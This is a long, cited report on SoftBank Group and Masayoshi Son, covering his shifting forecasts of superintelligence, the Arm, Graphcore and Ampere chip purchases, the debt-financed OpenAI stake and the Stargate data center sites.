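# SoftBank Group and Masayoshi Son's bet on OpenAI, Stargate and superintelligence

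## Masayoshi Son's forecasts of superintelligence and the chip companies SoftBank bought

SoftBank Group is a Japanese investment holding company based in Tokyo. Masayoshi Son founded it and, at 69, still runs it as chairman and chief executive. It began as a distributor of personal computer software. In SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, a June 2025 letter to shareholders, Son described how the company moved from software into internet portals, broadband and mobile networks, and then into chips and AI. Today the group controls Arm, a British chip designer, and SoftBank Corp., a Japanese telecoms company. It also owns shares in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Son (2026), in *CEO Message*, put the group's net asset value (its holdings minus its debt) at ¥74 trillion, or about $460 billion, in June 2026.

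The group also runs the Vision Funds, which have invested in technology start-ups since 2017. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund put $45 billion into the first. Many of the start-ups later crashed in value, and by mid-2024 the funds had a combined cumulative loss of $2.4 billion (Bridge, 2024, *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*, Reuters).

Two older bets influence most judgements of Son. An early $20 million investment in Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, had grown to $75 billion by 2014, according to Wallstreetcn's *Masayoshi Son* (2024), a translated interview transcript. SoftBank lost billions of dollars on WeWork, which rented out shared offices, and Son promised in 2019 to learn from what he called a "very harsh lesson", according to Fortune (2024).

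Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than any human, which Son puts at 10,000 times more capable. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes realising ASI as the company's mission, AGI as a milestone on the way, and massive compute as essential to both. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Data centers supply it, and the industry states their size in gigawatts (GW), a unit of power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Son has used this comparison for a planned 10 GW site in Ohio, according to *Son Masayoshi says there is no time to retire* (Seo, 2026).

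### The forecasts, 2017 to 2026

In February 2017 Son told the Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's annual conference in Barcelona, that computers would pass human intelligence within thirty years, or by about 2047. He said they would have an IQ 1,000 times the average person's (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*).

In October 2023, at SoftBank World, the group's yearly Tokyo conference for business customers, Son forecast that AGI would arrive within ten years and have ten times the intelligence of all humans combined (Reuters, 2023). Maruccia, in *SoftBank CEO says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be here*, gave 2030 as the date for AGI and added that Son expected ASI, which would be 10,000 times as intelligent as humans, within twenty years.

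Eight months later, at SoftBank Group's shareholders' meeting on 21 June 2024, Son shortened his forecast for ASI from twenty years to within ten. He said it would consist of many models that communicate with one another like neurons in a brain. He expected AGI in three to five years and said it would be about ten times smarter than humans. *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade* (Robson, 2024) also reported that creating ASI had become Son's life purpose. At the next SoftBank World, on 3 October 2024, Son shortened his AGI forecast to two or three years, according to The Japan Times (2024).

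Son gave his most detailed forecast on 29 October 2024, at an investment conference in Riyadh. He defined AGI as equal to the human brain and ASI as 10,000 times smarter, and expected ASI by 2035. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript, he estimated that it would take 400 GW of data center power, 200 million chips and $9 trillion in cumulative spending. Reuters misreported the spending as $900 trillion and Wallstreetcn's own headline as $900 billion, but Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in 'Super-AI' isn't that much, says SoftBank CEO* agrees with the transcript. The transcript's figures also work out to $45,000 and two kilowatts per chip, a plausible price for an AI chip of that time and its share of the building around it. Son added that 400 GW exceeds the total power of the United States, but it is somewhat less than the average output of American power plants, which generate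 around 4,200 terawatt-hours a year, or about 480 GW.

In Riyadh, Son said that spending $9 trillion on the ASI build-out would be reasonable even if what he called the most negative critics were right and ASI changed only 5% of things in ten years. His June 2025 letter predicted that within ten years a small number of ASI companies would generate at least 5% of world GDP, at profit margins approaching 50%. The letter put that 5% at about ¥1,300 trillion a year, or $9 trillion at its exchange rate, so about two years of profit would pay for the whole build-out. The calculation depends on the 5% figure, for which Son gave no argument beyond treating it as the pessimist's estimate.

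On 3 February 2025 Son appeared in Tokyo with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to launch an AI service for large companies. He now expected AGI sooner than in two or three years, according to *Softbank CEO cooperates with OpenAI and believes in AGI soon* by heise online, which suspected that he had adopted Altman's definition of the term. SoftBank (2025) gave no date for AGI in its own account of the day. At the shareholders' meeting that June, Son gave no date but said he wanted SoftBank to be the organiser of the ASI industry, in a position like that of Microsoft, Amazon or Google, according to a Reuters report carried by WKZO.

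Son's forecast changed sharply in June 2026, when he said ASI was "coming in the next two years", or by about mid-2028 (Quartz, 2026, citing CNBC). He was vaguer with shareholders on 24 June. Quartr's machine-compiled *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) gives his forecast as "in the next decade". In a letter published that day, Son described bringing ASI to life as the task of his seventies, which run from 2027 to 2037.

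At SoftBank's conference in July 2026, Son said AI would need $5 trillion of investment every year by 2040. He said this investment would be "a rounding error" if AI revenue reached 20% of world GDP. *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he did not explain how he had reached the figure. In Kyoto on 4 October he repeated the 20% as a forecast and put it at $46 trillion, according to 卜, in *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”*. An investment of $5 trillion would be 11% of that revenue, which is affordable but too large to call a rounding error. His forecast of AI's share of world GDP had also quadrupled in about a year, although the target date was only five years later.

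### What "10,000 times smarter" could measure

Son explained the figure of 10,000 to South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, in December 2025. He said that the human brain exceeds a goldfish's by that factor and that ASI will exceed ours by the same factor, so "we will become fish". AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025) does not give the unit. If Son was counting neurons, the ratio is about right, since a human brain has about 86 billion and a zebrafish, a small relative of the goldfish, has around ten million. But neuron count is a poor measure of intelligence, as an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person.

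IQ, the unit Son used in his 2017 forecast, is also a poor measure of superintelligence. An IQ score shows where a person falls in the range of human scores, which have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. No test could produce a score of 100,000, a thousand times the average, and such a score would have no meaning.

The figure of 10,000 makes most sense as a quantity of work. A data center running 10,000 copies of a human-level system would do as much thinking as 10,000 people, and Son's 2024 description of models acting as neurons suggests this reading. On this reading, getting from AGI to ASI takes more chips and electricity and perhaps little new science, which would benefit SoftBank because it invests in both chips and electricity. The step would also be much smaller than the gap between a goldfish and a person, because 10,000 goldfish together still could not think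 like a person. Son has used the same figure for both ideas, and he has not named a test that would show in 2028 whether ASI had arrived.

Son has also changed his definition of AGI. In October 2023 it had to surpass all of humanity combined by a factor of ten. By June 2024 it had to be ten times smarter than humans, and in Riyadh four months later it only had to equal one human brain. AGI therefore seems closer partly because the definition has become less demanding. By June 2026 Son was describing ChatGPT as already past AGI on many subjects, according to CEOInterviews' *Masayoshi Son on AI impact*, a compiled profile. That may be fair by the Riyadh definition, but ChatGPT is far from meeting the 2023 one.

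Son kept the factor for ASI at 10,000 but brought the date forward from about 2043 to 2034 or 2035, and then to 2028. In June 2026 he said that the ten years he gave in 2024 were deliberately cautious and that "in my mind, I thought it was coming in four years". That would have meant 2028, so by this account his real forecast has not changed since 2024. It also makes his public record less useful for judging his accuracy, because he published one date while privately expecting another.

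Son's reasons for his forecasts have become more specific. In 2023 he argued that AI was already teaching and training itself. In 2026 he said he had learned from Altman and OpenAI's engineers that "a model is designing" a future model. Each model would then produce a smarter successor until human engineers could no longer keep up, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models with reporters and pointed instead to GPT-5.3-Codex, whose early versions had helped diagnose its own training runs, oversee its deployment and evaluate its test results. Those tasks are a real contribution to building a model but fall well short of designing one.

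Others in the field had moved closer to Son's view by then. In December 2025, AFP wrote that scientists still considered ASI a long way off, with AGI possible within a decade. Six months later, Quartz reported that OpenAI's researchers saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems. Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It added that no AI could yet develop its own successor without human help, but that this might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. The OpenAI and Anthropic statements support the mechanism Son describes, but they don't give a date for superintelligence or imply a factor of 10,000.

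### Danger and regulation

Son has talked about the dangers of superintelligence for as long as he has predicted when it will arrive, usually briefly and with a reassurance. In Riyadh he said an unregulated superintelligence could be very dangerous and compared the rules it needs to those for cars. Asked about people who would build a harmful one on purpose, he replied that they could not afford the hundreds of billions of dollars it would cost. That cost is some protection against a small group starting from nothing, but not against a hostile government, the theft of a finished model, or a well-meaning company that builds a system it cannot control.

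Son addressed this last case in his letter of June 2025. He wrote that an AI more capable than humans but without empathy "could pose significant risks", then added, "I do not, however, believe AI is that foolish." His reason was that humanity had created and nurtured it. In Seoul that December, he compared people under ASI to pets whose owners try to keep them happy, and pointed out that ASI "does not eat protein". Lee laughed and said he was now a bit concerned. In his letter of June 2026, Son instead described ASI as a tool, a colleague and a partner. He has not explained which of the two relationships he expects or what would bring it about.

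Son's tone changed in Kyoto in October 2026, after a run of security breaches by AI models. He said superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous", and that countries would have to build trust in one another to control it. Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*, noted that Bloomberg found the remark uncharacteristic. It is also hard to reconcile with the Riyadh argument that bad actors would lack the money for superintelligence.

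Son called for speed both before and after this warning. Four months earlier, announcing data centers in France beside President Emmanuel Macron, he had called speed a matter of national security and said there was "no choice" but to go fast. Nine days after Kyoto, nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026) summarised an interview in which he again wanted AI development to accelerate, with "good" AI agents and rules like those for cars to deal with cyberattacks and misbehaviour. He did not name a law, a regulator or a test that a model should have to pass in any of these remarks. By June 2026, Anthropic, which also profits from AI, had said that a collective slowdown among the laboratories "would likely be a good thing".

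### Son's interest in the forecast

SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for about 13% of the company. According to Quartr, it valued its stake in Arm at ¥55 trillion in June 2026, compared with a net asset value of ¥74 trillion for the whole group. Both holdings gain value, and SoftBank can borrow more, when investors believe that superintelligence is near and will need enormous numbers of chips. When Son predicts superintelligence, he is in effect forecasting demand for his own assets. He called talk of an AI bubble "an insult" in June 2026 and "absurd" in July.

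Son has backed his forecasts with money. "I am going all in," he wrote in 2025, and few other forecasters could lose so much by being wrong. This is good evidence that he means what he says, but weaker evidence that he is right, because he also meant what he said about WeWork. SoftBank's returns also depend on more than whether his predicted date is right. The company can profit for years from rising share prices without any superintelligence, and it can lose heavily if superintelligence arrives on time but a competitor of OpenAI builds it.

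Son's favourite comparison is with the early internet, where he was right about the technology but was nearly ruined. He told his interviewer in Riyadh that the internet was no bubble in 2000, because it went on to become bigger than before. In the same interview he recalled that SoftBank had lost 99% of its value in that crash and that he had twice come close to bankruptcy. Shareholders seem to have this risk in mind, since SoftBank's market value in June 2026 was half its net asset value. Kageyama (2026) reports in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* that by November SoftBank's shares had lost about a third of their value in a year, and that it reported a quarterly loss of ¥1.1 trillion.

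### Arm, Graphcore and Ampere

Son likens the AI industry to the board game Othello, in which a player who holds the four corners can flip pieces across the whole board. For him, the corners are AI models, semiconductors, data centers with their power supply, and robots. He has bet on OpenAI for models, and SoftBank has bought three semiconductor companies.

Arm was the first chip company SoftBank bought and is by far the largest. It designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, which build their own chips around them and pay a royalty on each. Nearly every smartphone runs on its architecture. SoftBank completed the purchase in September 2016 for about $32 billion (Techzine gives the figure in euros), listed the company on the stock market again in 2023 and kept around 90% of the shares. Arm worked mainly on chips for phones in 2016, as Son acknowledges in his 2025 letter,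 although he made the Barcelona forecast only five months after the purchase and now presents Arm as a foundation of his plan for ASI. It gained its place in data centers later. According to the same letter, Arm-based chips were expected to make up as many as half of the new server chips that the largest cloud companies adopted in 2025.

Son's case for Arm in AI depends on the difference between two kinds of chip. Graphics processors (GPUs), in which Nvidia specialises, do many simple calculations at once and powered the first wave of chatbots and image generators. Central processors (CPUs) run whole systems and handle varied, step-by-step work. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need more CPUs, and Arm's designs use little electricity at a time when power limits how much anyone can build. Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son* quotes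 Son's conclusion at the 2026 shareholders' meeting that CPUs would play the more central role. The technical point is reasonable, but an agent still needs GPUs or similar chips to run its underlying AI model. Twenty months earlier, in Riyadh, Son had given Nvidia as his example of an undervalued chip company.

In July 2024, SoftBank bought Graphcore, a British company that had designed an AI processor as an alternative to the GPU, for an undisclosed price. It announced the $6.5 billion purchase of Ampere, an American designer of server CPUs on Arm's architecture, in March 2025 and completed it on 25 November, according to SoftBank Group's *Press Releases*. In his 2025 letter, Son wrote that the two purchases were meant to give the group, together with Arm, everything it needed for "end-to-end chip design". Graphcore and Ampere employed people who had taken whole chips to market, while Arm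 had sold parts of a design.

In March 2026 Arm announced the AGI CPU, a processor for data centers that run AI agents and the first chip under Arm's own name. The "AGI" is marketing, since a CPU does not make the software it runs generally intelligent. Arm now also sells finished chips, which puts it in competition with some of the companies that license its designs. Ampere's engineers cannot have contributed much to the AGI CPU, as they had been part of SoftBank for only four months when it was announced. According to Quartr's digest of a later investor presentation, the AGI CPU delivers about twice the performance per rack, but the digest does not name the chip used for comparison. In his June 2026 letter, Son named only Arm under semiconductors, omitting Graphcore and Ampere.

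Arm has so far done what Son said it would as an investment. The stock market valued it at ¥61 trillion (about $377 billion) in June 2026, nearly twelve times what SoftBank paid. Quartr's digest lists quarterly revenue of $1,443 million, which must be Arm's, since SoftBank's own sales are ¥2.2 trillion a quarter. At that rate, the June valuation was about 65 times Arm's annual revenue, which makes sense only if demand for its chips grows on something like the scale Son predicts.

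## The OpenAI investment and the debt behind it

Arm's rising share price made banks more willing to lend to SoftBank, which used much of the credit to buy shares in OpenAI. The stake cost SoftBank twice as much as Arm had. OpenAI pays no dividend, and its shares do not trade on a stock exchange. SoftBank therefore has to pay the interest on its loans from other sources, and it can repay the loans only by selling assets or borrowing again.

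### How SoftBank acquired its 13%

SoftBank first invested in OpenAI through its second Vision Fund and had spent $2.2 billion by March 2025. That month it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion that valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. The Next Web gives this pre-money valuation as $300 billion, but that figure includes the $40 billion.

SoftBank kept $30 billion of the investment and offered the rest to other investors, who put in $11 billion. It paid $7.5 billion in April and $22.5 billion on 26 December, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Two months later it agreed to invest another $30 billion in three equal instalments. By then OpenAI's pre-money valuation had nearly tripled, to $730 billion.

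| Date | SoftBank's payment | Pre-money valuation | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | $2.2bn | Several purchases | $2.2bn |
| April 2025 | $7.5bn | $260bn | $9.7bn |
| 26 December 2025 | $22.5bn | $260bn | $32.2bn |
| Unlisted, before February 2026 | $2.4bn | Probably employee shares | $34.6bn |
| 1 April 2026 | $10bn | $730bn | $44.6bn |
| 1 July 2026 | $10bn | $730bn | $54.6bn |
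| 1 October 2026 | $10bn | $730bn | $64.6bn |

SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) puts its total investment before the last three tranches at $34.6 billion, which is $2.4 billion more than the sum of the payments it announced individually. SoftBank most likely spent the difference on shares from OpenAI's staff. It was among the buyers when employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. SoftBank Group's *半期報告書*, its half-year report for 2025, also counts the vehicles that hold employees' shares as part of "OpenAI".

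SoftBank got a much smaller share of OpenAI for its later money. The 2026 funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, including the new money, so SoftBank's last $30 billion bought about 3.5% of the company. Its first $34.6 billion had bought a stake that was still more than 9% after OpenAI issued the new shares. On average, SoftBank invested at a valuation of about $500 billion, and it will lose money on the stake if OpenAI ends up worth less than that.

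The 2025 agreement gave SoftBank a "1x liquidation preference". If another company bought OpenAI or OpenAI closed down, SoftBank would get back what it had paid under that agreement before ordinary shareholders received anything. A stock market listing would end this protection, because the shares would automatically convert into ordinary ones.

### The restructuring condition

The March 2025 agreement also made part of the money depend on OpenAI changing its structure. At the time, a non-profit controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm. Investors in the arm could earn only a capped return, and anything above the cap went to the non-profit. SoftBank Group required the arm to complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances by early 2026. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits, so in practice OpenAI had to replace the capped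 claims with normal shares. If it missed the deadline, the round would shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion, and SoftBank's part from $30 billion to $17.5 billion.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's board. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, received about 27%.

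SoftBank's condition probably sped up this change more than it caused it. OpenAI had published its plan for a public benefit corporation in December 2024, three months before the agreement, and investors in its October 2024 funding round could already ask for their money back if it failed to restructure within two years. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have gone to court to block the plan, had more influence on the outcome than SoftBank did. After talks with them in May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control. That concession did not put SoftBank's money at risk, because the condition covered how profits were divided, not who controlled the company.

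The threat also weakened as OpenAI's valuation rose. By October 2025 investors were buying employees' shares at a $500 billion valuation, while SoftBank had the right to buy at $260 billion. OpenAI could probably have replaced the missing money on better terms, although not necessarily by December.

### From selling shares to borrowing

In 2025 SoftBank raised money through loans and asset sales. It planned to fund the April payment by borrowing from Mizuho and other banks. Between June and December it sold $12.73 billion of shares in T-Mobile, the American mobile operator, according to The Next Web. Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025) reported that SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October and meant to put part of the proceeds into OpenAI. SoftBank had also increased a loan secured on its Arm shares from $13.5 billion to $20 billion,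 according to Fortune (2025).

SoftBank funded the 2026 tranches mainly with debt. In March, five banks agreed to lend it up to $40 billion through a bridge loan, a short-term loan used until longer-term funding is in place. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists the lenders as JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Japan's three largest banks. The loan requires no collateral and must be repaid by 25 March 2027. SoftBank borrowed $10 billion under the agreement on 1 April and another $10 billion on 1 July, and passed each sum to OpenAI the same day.

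SoftBank planned to repay the last $25.9 billion of the bridge loan on 15 September, six months early. Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reported that about 20 banks had just lent SoftBank $11.87 billion for two years, more than the $10 billion it had sought. The refinancing moved the due date for much of the debt from March 2027 to the second half of 2028, without reducing what SoftBank owed.

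SoftBank had to borrow again for the October tranche. It offered investors $10 billion of dollar bonds and €1 billion of euro bonds (李, *软银寻求超110亿美元垃圾债融资，OpenAI押注与Arm抵押贷款推高杠杆风险*, 2026). The money was due to arrive on 29 September, two days before SoftBank had to pay OpenAI (虎嗅网, *孙正义又去借钱了，百亿美元继续押注OpenAI*, 2026). Earlier in September, the yield on SoftBank's existing dollar bonds due in 2031 had reached 8.2%, up from 6.7% in January. At 8%, interest on the $30 billion that SoftBank invested in 2026 would be $2.4 billion a year.

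SoftBank also borrowed $10 billion on terms that depend on OpenAI's value. It first sought that amount in April 2026, then cut its target to as little as $6 billion after several lenders objected to the valuation of OpenAI's shares, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank cuts OpenAI-backed margin loan target by 40% to $6bn* (2026). It eventually raised the full amount. The formal collateral is the borrower's cash account, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (2026), although many reports describe the OpenAI shares as collateral. If those shares lose enough value, the lenders can demand more cash or early repayment at a time when the shares, SoftBank's largest unlisted holding, would be harder to sell.

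### What a fall in prices would do

SoftBank records its OpenAI shares at fair value, an estimate of what they would sell for today. It updates the estimate every quarter and books any change as profit or loss, even though no money changes hands. From July to September 2025, it gained ¥2.16 trillion on OpenAI, most of the group's ¥2.5 trillion net profit, according to DealStreetAsia's *SoftBank Group's Q2 profit doubles to $16.6b on OpenAI gains*. The gain, about $14 billion, was more than SoftBank had paid OpenAI by then, because its right to buy more shares at the old price had also become valuable.

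For an unlisted company, the best evidence of fair value is usually the price in the latest funding round. At the end of September 2026, SoftBank valued the $54.6 billion it had invested at $99.6 billion, which matches OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in the March round. Its $45 billion gain had not changed since the end of March, when Envalith valued the stake at $79.6 billion on $34.6 billion invested. With all three tranches paid, a new round priced 10% higher or lower would raise or lower the stake's value by about $11 billion.

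SoftBank measures its debt with a loan-to-value ratio (LTV), its adjusted net debt divided by the value of what it owns. Its policy is to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and below 35% in an emergency, and to hold enough cash to repay two years of maturing bonds. The ratio understates total borrowing because SoftBank excludes loans secured on particular shares, such as its Arm loan, from the debt and instead subtracts them from the value of those shares.

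At the end of June 2026, SoftBank's LTV was 13.0% and its net asset value was ¥72.3 trillion, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary*. Its net debt was ¥10.8 trillion, so its holdings were worth about ¥83 trillion. Arm accounted for about ¥55 trillion of this. OpenAI accounted for about ¥14.6 trillion, if the April tranche is added at cost to the March valuation. SoftBank then paid OpenAI another $20 billion, in July and October. If it borrowed the full amount, its net debt and its holdings both grew by about ¥3.3 trillion. The table gives the LTV before and after those payments, with all other prices held at their June level.

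| Change in value | LTV on the June 2026 figures | LTV after the July and October payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 16% |
| OpenAI falls by half | 14% | 18% |
| OpenAI and Arm both fall by half | 22% | 28% |

On these figures, the LTV would be about 21% even if OpenAI were worthless, which is within SoftBank's normal limit. Arm's share price affects the ratio much more and can move quickly. SoftBank's net asset value was ¥40.1 trillion at the end of March, according to SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*, and rose by four-fifths in the next three months. If net asset value fell back to the March level while the later debt remained, the LTV would be about 26%. 虎嗅网 wrote in September that SoftBank's net debt had risen from ¥8.2 trillion to ¥10.8 trillion, and that the ratio had improved only because Arm's shares had risen faster.

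The two prices could well fall together, since both depend on how much companies spend on AI. The LTV also leaves out the difficulty of selling. SoftBank owns so much of Arm that a large sale would push down the price of the shares it kept.

### The November loss and OpenAI's slowing growth

In November 2026, SoftBank reported a loss of ¥1.1 trillion (about $7 billion) for July to September, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years. Analysts had expected a small profit. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) attributed the result partly to $3.7 billion of losses on power equipment for data centers and to declines in other holdings, such as the e-commerce company Coupang. SoftBank also lacked the large OpenAI gain that had lifted its profit a year earlier.

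Meanwhile, SoftBank's financing costs had roughly doubled. Its interest expenses in April to June were ¥147.3 billion higher than a year earlier, according to 虎嗅网. At that rate, SoftBank would pay about $3.6 billion more a year. It has to pay this interest in cash, while its gains on OpenAI remain unrealized until it sells.

A stock market listing would give SoftBank a public market for its OpenAI shares, but Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026 while it dealt with safety concerns. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on the next trading day. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. That would still be before the two-year loan of September 2026 falls due, but a second delay of a year or more might push the listing past that date.

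OpenAI's revenue growth has also slowed. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. This is an informal figure that combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Forlini reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and the valuation it was seeking.

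One person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years of spending at the 2026 rate. OpenAI may also have come close to the revenue it promised investors for this year. It forecast $36 billion, according to 虎嗅网, and the quarterly figures and run rates suggest a total of around $35 billion. The same forecast's figure for 2030, $350 billion, is more doubtful. To reach it, OpenAI would have to increase revenue by more than 75% a year for four years, and it expects to use up $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030. It could still reach that target after a few flat months, but they make it harder to persuade new investors to accept a valuation above $852 billion.

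SoftBank's lenders have reacted sharply to the slowdown. In September its credit rating was BB+, one step below investment grade, or "junk". By 5 December the price of insuring its debt against default for five years had risen to about 585 basis points, the highest since August 2009, according to 凤凰网's *软银信用风险创2009年以来新高，压垮它的是OpenAI* (2026). At that price, insuring $10 million of SoftBank's debt costs $585,000 a year. If creditors recovered 40% of their money after a default, that price would imply a chance of default of roughly 10% a year. The chance investors actually expect is lower, because sellers of such insurance also charge for bearing the risk. SoftBank's shares had fallen about 60% from their June peak.

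### The argument over concentration

Critics object to the size of SoftBank's stake in OpenAI and to how many parts of SoftBank depend on OpenAI. Singh lists four roles for OpenAI: an investment, a source of reported profit, a reference price for a loan, and the future tenant of data centers that SoftBank is developing. If OpenAI ran short of money, SoftBank could at the same time lose money on its stake, face a demand for cash from its lenders, and have an important tenant that was struggling to pay rent. It would also be under pressure to invest more to protect its existing investment.

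In February 2026 an analyst asked Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank's finance chief, what the group would do as its loan-to-value ratio (LTV) approached its 25% limit. Goto replied that the limit was an internal policy and not a condition of its loans, and that SoftBank might exceed it temporarily, according to SoftBank Group's record of the call. In his annual review he credited the growth of the portfolio and the group's strong relationships with banks and investors with making its large investments possible.

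Goto's answer is reasonable about solvency. On the June figures SoftBank owned far more than it owed, and about 20 banks were still willing to lend to it in September. Analysts at Macquarie described its balance sheet as resilient after the November results. But a breach of an internal limit would still matter if it led to a lower credit rating or made new loans more expensive, because SoftBank relies on new loans to repay old ones. Goto had become more cautious by November, when he said falling share prices and rising borrowing costs meant this was not the time to invest aggressively.

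SoftBank could reduce its debt by selling other assets. IFR noted in February that Son could raise cash from about $30 billion of listed shares, but that this would leave SoftBank even more exposed to OpenAI. By June, Arm and OpenAI together made up more than four-fifths of SoftBank's assets.

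## Stargate and the data centers SoftBank is building for OpenAI

SoftBank is also due to become one of OpenAI's landlords, under a plan that began with Stargate. Son, Altman and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, announced the venture at the White House with President Donald Trump on 21 January 2025. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. According to Just Security, Trump said the venture would invest "$500 billion at least" and create more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately".

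Stargate's first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an AI investment company from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son became chairman. Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners.

The partners did not explain where the $500 billion would come from. IBTimes UK's *SoftBank, OpenAI Team Up To Launch £405 Billion 'Stargate' AI Infrastructure Project* reported that they were still looking for more investors. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, wrote on X that the partners did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion, but Altman denied it.

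The partners could start without the full $500 billion because developers usually borrow for one data center at a time, against the rent a tenant has agreed to pay. But they needed a tenant that lenders trusted, and OpenAI had no investment-grade credit rating. SoftBank's part of the plan also started slowly. At the end of September 2026, 20 months after the launch, its subsidiary SB Energy had $4.6 billion of debt and no working data center, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026).

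### Who builds which site

"Stargate" soon came to mean OpenAI's data center projects in general, and each site has its own developer and lenders. The best-known site, in Abilene, Texas, is built by a developer called Crusoe, not SoftBank. Oracle rents the buildings, fills them with Nvidia chips and sells the compute to OpenAI. In 2025, Oracle agreed to supply another 4.5 GW of capacity from other sites.

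| Site | Developer | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, for Oracle | About 1.2 GW | First buildings running since September 2025 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 0.75 IT-GW | Under construction |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Part of 1.5 GW planned jointly with Milam County | Missing from SB Energy's November list of projects |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | 8 IT-GW | Leased, but not under construction |

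An IT-GW counts only the power that reaches the computers, not cooling or other uses. That explains part of the difference between the 0.75 IT-GW in Milam County and the 1.2 GW lease that OpenAI (2026) announced for the site in January. Pike County should get 8 IT-GW from 10 GW of power, and at that ratio Milam County would have about 0.96 IT-GW. SB Energy has therefore either reduced the project or kept more power in reserve.

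SB Energy is also building Cosmos, a small 50-megawatt data center whose tenant is SoftBank, according to Renaissance Capital. SB Energy expected its first rent from a data center in late 2026. OpenAI said in September 2025 that SoftBank had broken ground at Lordstown and would open the site in 2026, but SB Energy's filing of 19 November 2026 does not list it. SoftBank may be developing it through another company.

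### The Pike County campus

Pike County, in southern Ohio, accounts for about nine-tenths of SB Energy's contracted capacity. The campus there is at and around a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon. SB Energy will build, own and operate it, and OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to rent about 8 IT-GW for 20 years. *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证* reports that OpenAI signed 17 separate leases. The county expects up to 17 buildings, so each probably has its own lease.

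OpenAI starts paying only when finished capacity is available, so SB Energy bears most of the risk of delay and has to spend money on construction years before it collects rent. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and construction to end in 2032, provided that the project gets its infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

SB Energy has little experience with projects of this kind. It began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and moved into data centers in 2025, when it bought a company that builds and runs them, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). In June 2026, its operating assets were about 2.2 GW of solar farms and batteries.

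The exact location has also shifted. In April the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) described a data center on leased federal land, which is still being cleaned up after decades of radioactive contamination. SB Energy's application for help with federal permits, *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, instead described about 2,700 acres of private land next door. OpenAI has since said that the campus will use both. Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March, but in November SB Energy still classed the entire campus as not under construction.

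Nvidia estimates that each gigawatt of data center capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion in total (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). At that price, Pike County's 8 GW would cost $400 billion to $480 billion, nearly as much as all of Stargate, and construction would end three years after Stargate's four-year schedule.

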